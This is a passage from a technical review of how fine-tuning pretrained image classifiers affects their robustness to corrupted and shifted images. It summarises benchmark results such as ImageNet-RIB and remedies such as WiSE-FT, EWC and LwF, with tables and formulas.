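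Andreassen and colleagues trained only the output layer of the pretrained BiT networks and kept the features fixed, so feature distortion can't explain their main ImageNet curves. In a separate CIFAR-10 test of the six other networks, effective robustness was about the same whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network. Fine-tuning probably has two separate effects. Learning to classify ImageNet brings a network closer to the usual relation between clean and shifted accuracy, even with fixed features, and changing the features can also lower accuracy on very different images.

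The second effect could apply to the networks in the matched comparisons, because the BiT and ViT networks started fine-tuning with an output layer of zeros and the usual procedure had no linear probing stage. It isn't clear whether corrupted images differ enough from clean ones for distortion to matter. Heavy noise adds patterns that are rare in clean photos, so it may count as a large shift, while a small change in brightness probably doesn't. Kumar and colleagues didn't include ImageNet-C among their ten shifts, so LP-FT's effect on corrupted images is unknown.

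### Fine-tuning at a higher resolution

Fine-tuning often also changes the image resolution. Networks are usually trained on random crops resized to a fixed size and tested on a center crop, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. FixRes corrects this mismatch.

Djolonga and colleagues tested networks at eight resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels a side, with and without FixRes. On ImageNet-C, most networks did best at or near the resolution they had trained on, and FixRes rarely changed this, since enlarging the 224-pixel images adds no detail. But on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, a higher resolution usually raised accuracy significantly, and FixRes often raised it further. These gains are somewhat overstated because Djolonga and colleagues picked the best resolution using the test results, which wouldn't be possible in practice.

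FixRes lowered the widest WSL model's effective robustness without making it worse on corrupted images, so a study that tracks ImageNet-C performance during fine-tuning would need to keep the resolution fixed. Andreassen and colleagues used 224 pixels for both ImageNet training and testing, so a change in resolution doesn't explain the decline they found.

FixRes didn't help BiT networks, which had already been adjusted in a similar way. Their recommended resolution was almost always the best one, except on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Testing them at another resolution would therefore probably not raise their ImageNet-C scores.

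## Further fine-tuning on small datasets and ways to keep robustness

People often fine-tune an ImageNet-1k classifier a second time, on a much smaller set of images for their own task. This can undo some of the robustness gained from pretraining. A released network's ImageNet-C score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles corrupted images after this fine-tuning.

### ImageNet-RIB

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). It consists of eight test sets that differ from ordinary ImageNet photos: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C, a set of sketches, and two sets of cartoons and drawings that software produced from the ImageNet-1k validation images. The main experiments start from networks that have already trained on ImageNet-1k and go as follows:

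1. Measure the network's accuracy on all eight sets.
2. Fine-tune the network on one set, with 10 passes through its images.
3. Measure accuracy on the other seven sets again and average the changes.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with the next set, until each of the eight has served once for fine-tuning.

If $A^{(j)}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the original accuracy on set $j$ and $A^{(j)}_{i}$ is the accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the robustness improvement for set $i$ is

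$$\mathrm{RI}_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A^{(j)}_{i}-A^{(j)}_{\mathrm{pre}}\right)$$

The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of the eight values. It is a change in accuracy, not adjusted for clean accuracy.

Fine-tuning an ImageNet-1k ViT-B/16 with AugReg on ImageNetV2 raised its accuracy by 10.2 points on ImageNet-A, 4.1 on ObjectNet, 3.9 on ImageNet-R, 1.4 on ImageNet-C, 1.3 on drawings and 1.2 on sketches, but lowered it by 1.5 points on cartoons. The average gain is 2.9 points, and about half of it comes from ImageNet-A.

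The next table gives the results of ordinary fine-tuning for five ViT-B/16 networks. The accuracies are averages over the eight sets, in percent.

| Pretraining data | Before | mRI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 50.1 | −0.1 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's captioned images | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B captioned images | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

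The LAION-2B network started as the most accurate of the five and ended with about half the accuracy of the ImageNet-1k network. The ImageNet-21k network with AugReg lost 5.5 points but still finished first, so a network with a negative mRI can still be a good choice.

That loss of 5.5 points doesn't seem to be a general effect of pretraining on ImageNet-21k. With AugReg, a ViT-S/16 lost 2.3 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 3.2 after pretraining on ImageNet-1k alone, while a ViT-B/32 hardly changed with either dataset. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet-1k lost 5.2 points. So more pretraining data didn't consistently lead to larger losses among the supervised networks.

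The ImageNet-1k network's positive mRI (+1.3) is less encouraging than it looks. Its best result, +5.9, came from fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, but the gains were all on cartoons (+26.0) and drawings (+31.1), which come from the same validation images as ImageNet-C. On the five sets without this overlap, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on average. Using −3.1 instead of +5.9 would lower the network's mRI to about +0.2.

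### Why the caption-pretrained networks collapsed

In these experiments, the collapse appeared only in networks pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and it grew with the number of pairs. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP networks that had never trained on ImageNet-1k. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on 100 million pairs lost 7.3 points and ended at 31.3% accuracy. With 400 million pairs, it lost 23.8 points and ended at 18.8%. With 2 billion, it lost 33.0 points and ended at 15.7%, the lowest of the three.

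None of the supervised networks collapsed under the same settings, but they weren't pretrained on JFT-300M or Instagram hashtags. Their largest pretraining dataset was ImageNet-21k, which Hwang and colleagues put at 14 million images. CLIP networks pretrained on 12 and 15 million pairs didn't collapse either, losing 7.1 and 2.6 points. The results therefore can't separate the effect of captions from that of very large datasets, and a BiT-L or WSL model might or might not collapse.

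The size of the collapse also depends on the settings for the second round of fine-tuning. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW, which scales each weight's step separately, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. OpenAI's network lost 5.7, and the two supervised networks in this test changed by +1.7 and −2.2. All four still learned the fine-tuning images almost perfectly.

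With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, however, the supervised networks also collapsed, losing 30.5 and 49.2 points, so supervised pretraining does not always prevent collapse. Caption-pretrained networks seem to tolerate a narrower range of settings, and their loss of 38 points mostly reflects a setting poorly suited to them. Part of the difference remains under the gentler setting, although CLIP networks fine-tuned on the small datasets without ImageNet-1k training first lost only 0.9 to 2.6 points there.

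These networks lost accuracy on clean images as well as robustness. After ordinary fine-tuning, the LAION-2B network's accuracy on clean ImageNet-1k images fell by 28.5 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg. In another test, fine-tuning a LAION-2B ViT-B/32 to recognize 196 kinds of car reduced its accuracy from 41.6% to 2.9% on ImageNet-C and from 66.6% to 6.8% on clean images. The network had largely lost the ability to recognize the ImageNet classes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

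Hwang and colleagues think the size of the fine-tuning dataset is a major factor in the loss of robustness. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B network on subsets of ImageNet-1k, smaller subsets caused larger losses. Overfitting is a less likely explanation, because the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg fitted its fine-tuning images fastest and its robustness didn't collapse. They tried freezing the layer whose output changed most, but this increased the loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points. The mechanism remains unknown.

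### What happened on ImageNet-C

One experiment used the ImageNet-1k validation images for the second round of fine-tuning. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four test sets.

| Pretraining data | ImageNet-C | Cartoons | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | +1.5 | +4.5 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | +3.2 | +9.4 | −3.4 | −0.5 |
| LAION-2B | −21.2 | −5.2 | −16.2 | −20.7 |

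Since ImageNet-C uses the same images, the networks had trained on the clean original of every test image, with its correct label. This inflates the gains. The accuracy of the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg rose 15.4 points to 99.9% on the clean images, but only 3.2 points on the corrupted copies. Its accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, which contains different photos.

The LAION-2B network also reached 99.9% on the clean images but lost 21.2 points on their corrupted copies. The overlap should have helped it, so the loss would probably have been larger on corrupted versions of unfamiliar photos.

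Most of the other fine-tuning sets don't share images with ImageNet-C. In the results Hwang and colleagues list, the ImageNet-1k ViT-B/16 with AugReg started at 56.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C and averaged 53.8% after fine-tuning on each of the other seven sets separately. ImageNetV2 raised its accuracy to 57.4%, drawings left it unchanged, and the other five sets lowered it. The network's average over all the test sets still went up.

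### Combining the old and new weights

The simplest remedy comes after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues developed for CLIP, mixes the weights from before and after:

$$W_{\mathrm{WiSE}}=\alpha W_{\mathrm{pre}}+(1-\alpha)W_{\mathrm{FT}}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the old network, and α = 0 gives the fine-tuned one. Hwang and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main comparison.

A network with two weights shows why a mixture can help. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and fine-tuning changes its weights from (2, 2) to (3, 1). In the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 3. In the old task, the input is (0, 1) and the correct answer is 2.

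- The old network predicts 2 for both inputs, so its squared error is 1 on the new task and 0 on the old one.
- The fine-tuned network predicts 3 and 1, so its squared error is 0 on the new task and 1 on the old one.
- With α = 0.5 the weights are (2.5, 1.5), and the squared error is 0.25 on each task.

The mixture's total error is 0.5, half that of either original network. With α = 0.7, the weights are (2.3, 1.7), which lowers the error on the old task to 0.09 but raises it on the new task to 0.49. In a deep network, the effect is less predictable, because averaging the weights of many layers doesn't average the predictions.

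WiSE-FT raised the mRI of the plain ImageNet-21k network from −0.1 to +2.5 and that of the AugReg version from −5.5 to +1.7. It also worked on ImageNet-C, where the ImageNet-1k network with AugReg kept at least its original accuracy after fine-tuning on each of the other seven sets.

The best mixture depends on the network. For the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg, α = 0.7 gave +2.3 points. For the LAION-2B network, α = 0.9 reduced the loss from 21.6 points to 2.4, but keeping nine tenths of the old network limits how much the mixture can learn of the new task. These results are also optimistic, because Hwang and colleagues chose α using the test results.

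Model soup extends the idea to more than two networks. In this case, it gives equal weight to the old network, the ordinary fine-tuned one, and two others fine-tuned with the methods EWC and LwF:

$$W_{\mathrm{soup}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(W_{\mathrm{pre}}+W_{\mathrm{FT}}+W_{\mathrm{EWC}}+W_{\mathrm{LwF}}\right)$$

The soup scored +2.7 for the plain ImageNet-21k network and +2.2 for the AugReg version, the best results for both. It beat WiSE-FT by only 0.2 and 0.5 points, and it needs three rounds of fine-tuning instead of one. The finished network is no larger or slower than the original.

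### Limiting changes during fine-tuning

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. It adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\left(\theta_k-\theta_k^{\mathrm{pre}}\right)^2$$

Here θₖ is one weight, θₖᵖʳᵉ is its old value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fₖ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old network's predictions are to that weight. At each training step, the penalty pulls the weight back toward its old value with a force proportional to both Fₖ and the distance it has moved, so weights with a small Fₖ can move almost freely.

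Learning without Forgetting (LwF) restricts the network's predictions instead of its weights. It runs each new image through the old network, records the class probabilities, and penalizes the fine-tuned network for departing from them:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(x)\right)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Training one network on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. LwF doesn't need the old training images, which is convenient when they are private, but it compares the new network's outputs with the old network's only on the new images.

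Linear probing is the most restrictive option, since it leaves the features unchanged. The table compares all these methods, along with LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning). The last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning on it, which measures how well each network learned the new task.

| Method | mRI, ImageNet-21k | mRI, ImageNet-21k with AugReg | mRI, LAION-2B | ImageNet-R (%), ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-R (%), ImageNet-21k with AugReg |
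|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.1 | −5.5 | −38.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Linear probing | +0.4 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 66.4 | 91.7 |
| LP-FT | +0.5 | −2.6 | −37.1 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| EWC | +1.4 | +0.6 | −12.5 | 65.6 | 91.2 |
| LwF | +1.6 | −1.0 | −33.9 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| WiSE-FT | +2.5 | +1.7 | −21.6 | 75.1 | 94.7 |
| Model soup | +2.7 | +2.2 | −17.9 | 78.3 | 96.5 |

The methods that keep the most robustness usually learn the new task less completely. LwF looks like a good compromise for the plain ImageNet-21k network, since it improved robustness by 1.6 points and lost only 2 points on ImageNet-R. WiSE-FT and model soup do better for the AugReg network, because they turn a loss of robustness into a gain and still reach about 95% or more on ImageNet-R.

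The ImageNet-R figures were measured on the images used in training, so they partly measure memorization. A variant of the benchmark held back a fifth of each fine-tuning set to decide when to stop training. For the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg, the mRI of every method in the table stayed within 0.4 points of its earlier value, so the ranking doesn't depend on training for exactly 10 passes.

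For the LAION-2B network, only linear probing came close to preserving accuracy. LwF barely helped, possibly because matching the old predictions on the new images does little to protect predictions on very different images. However, all of these scores come from the setting that caused the collapse. Switching to AdamW with a small learning rate helped more than EWC, LwF or either form of weight averaging did at the default settings.

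### Transfer to detection and segmentation

A user may also fine-tune a classifier for a different kind of task. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to object detection, which draws a box around each object, and to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. They report the share of the clean score that a network loses under corruption:

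$$\mathrm{Drop}=1-\frac{\text{mean score on corrupted images}}{\text{score on clean images}}$$

They first kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the parts specific to the new task. Under noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 36.1% of its detection score, while a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix lost 16.4%. For segmentation, the losses were 49.0% and 20.1%. Robustness to noise therefore carried over well when the features stayed fixed.

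Robustness carried over less well when Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network. The specially trained ResNet-50s still lost less performance than the ordinary one on detection and segmentation, but a small Swin Transformer with no special robustness training now did best on both. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least. They suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. They compared only ResNets and Swin Transformers, which also differ in training recipe, so this explanation needs more testing.

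They also compared models pretrained on different amounts of data. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the larger Swin-B lost more of its segmentation score under corruption than the smaller Swin-S. With pretraining on the full ImageNet (ImageNet-22k), Swin-B lost less than Swin-S. More data therefore seems to have improved robustness on a new task even after full fine-tuning. But the ImageNet-1k version of Swin-B was also a weak baseline in the earlier comparison of mCE scores, so this comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

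Training on distorted images during fine-tuning had mixed results. Yamada and Otani took a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet with PRIME, which applies random distortions, and used PRIME again when fine-tuning it. For segmentation, this raised the score on corrupted images from 28.6 to 30.6 and left the clean score almost unchanged. For detection, it lowered the clean score from 36.4 to 31.5 and the corrupted score from 28.3 to 24.8. The relative drop between clean and corrupted detection scores shrank slightly, from 22.3% to 21.2%, because the clean score fell by a larger proportion.

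### Pretraining data and robustness on a new task

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining data directly in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They fine-tuned networks to identify animals in about 130,000 photos from automatic cameras, then tested them on photos from the same cameras and from new ones. The change of cameras is a natural distribution shift rather than a corruption, and effective robustness here refers to performance on the new cameras.

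The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as no pretraining, but 25,000 images already gave a clear improvement, and larger subsets of ImageNet-1k added more. The content of the images mattered surprisingly little:

- Pretraining on ImageNet's object classes gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animal classes, even though the new task involved only animals.
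- With the total number of images fixed, using more classes gave the same result as using more images per class.
- Merging the 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones reduced effective robustness only slightly, and even five very broad classes were better than no pretraining.
- Computer-generated fractal patterns helped much less than the same number of photos.

In these results, CLIP networks pretrained on 15 million to 400 million captioned images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The extra data changed their accuracy but gave no further robustness at a given accuracy. The BiT comparisons gave a similar result for corruptions, although CLIP also differs in its training method.

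The CLIP networks also didn't collapse, unlike those in ImageNet-RIB. One reason may be that they were fine-tuned on a larger dataset than some in ImageNet-RIB, such as ImageNet-A, which has only 7,500 images. The tests also differed, as Ramanujan and colleagues tested the networks on the task they had just learned, while ImageNet-RIB measures how well a network still handles images unlike its latest training data.

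Ramanujan and colleagues' results also differ from those of Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness declined late in fine-tuning. Most of the networks in the Ramanujan study showed no such trend on the camera photos. The advantage of pretraining also depends on the task, since Miller and colleagues found no advantage on satellite images.

### Recent fine-tuning studies

A larger, more recent comparison of fine-tuning methods, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), covers 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, six datasets, two training losses designed for robustness and three ways of updating the weights. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best across five types of perturbation, ahead of the more popular attention-based networks. This supports supervised pretraining as a starting point, but all the networks were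 fine-tuned for robustness, so the result may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on a small set of corrupted images doesn't have to harm performance on clean ones. The ViTs fine-tuned on blur or noise in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* showed little or no change in accuracy on clean photos. On corrupted photos, fine-tuning mostly helped them rank the correct class first, since that class was often already among their top ten guesses.

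Some recent studies use ImageNet-C to check for side effects of fine-tuning. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tunes a ViT-B/16 so that its attention resembles where people look, and tests it on all 15 corruptions, but only at the highest severity. Accuracy at that severity is normally well below the average over all five severity levels, so its scores aren't comparable with the ImageNet-C averages from ImageNet-RIB.
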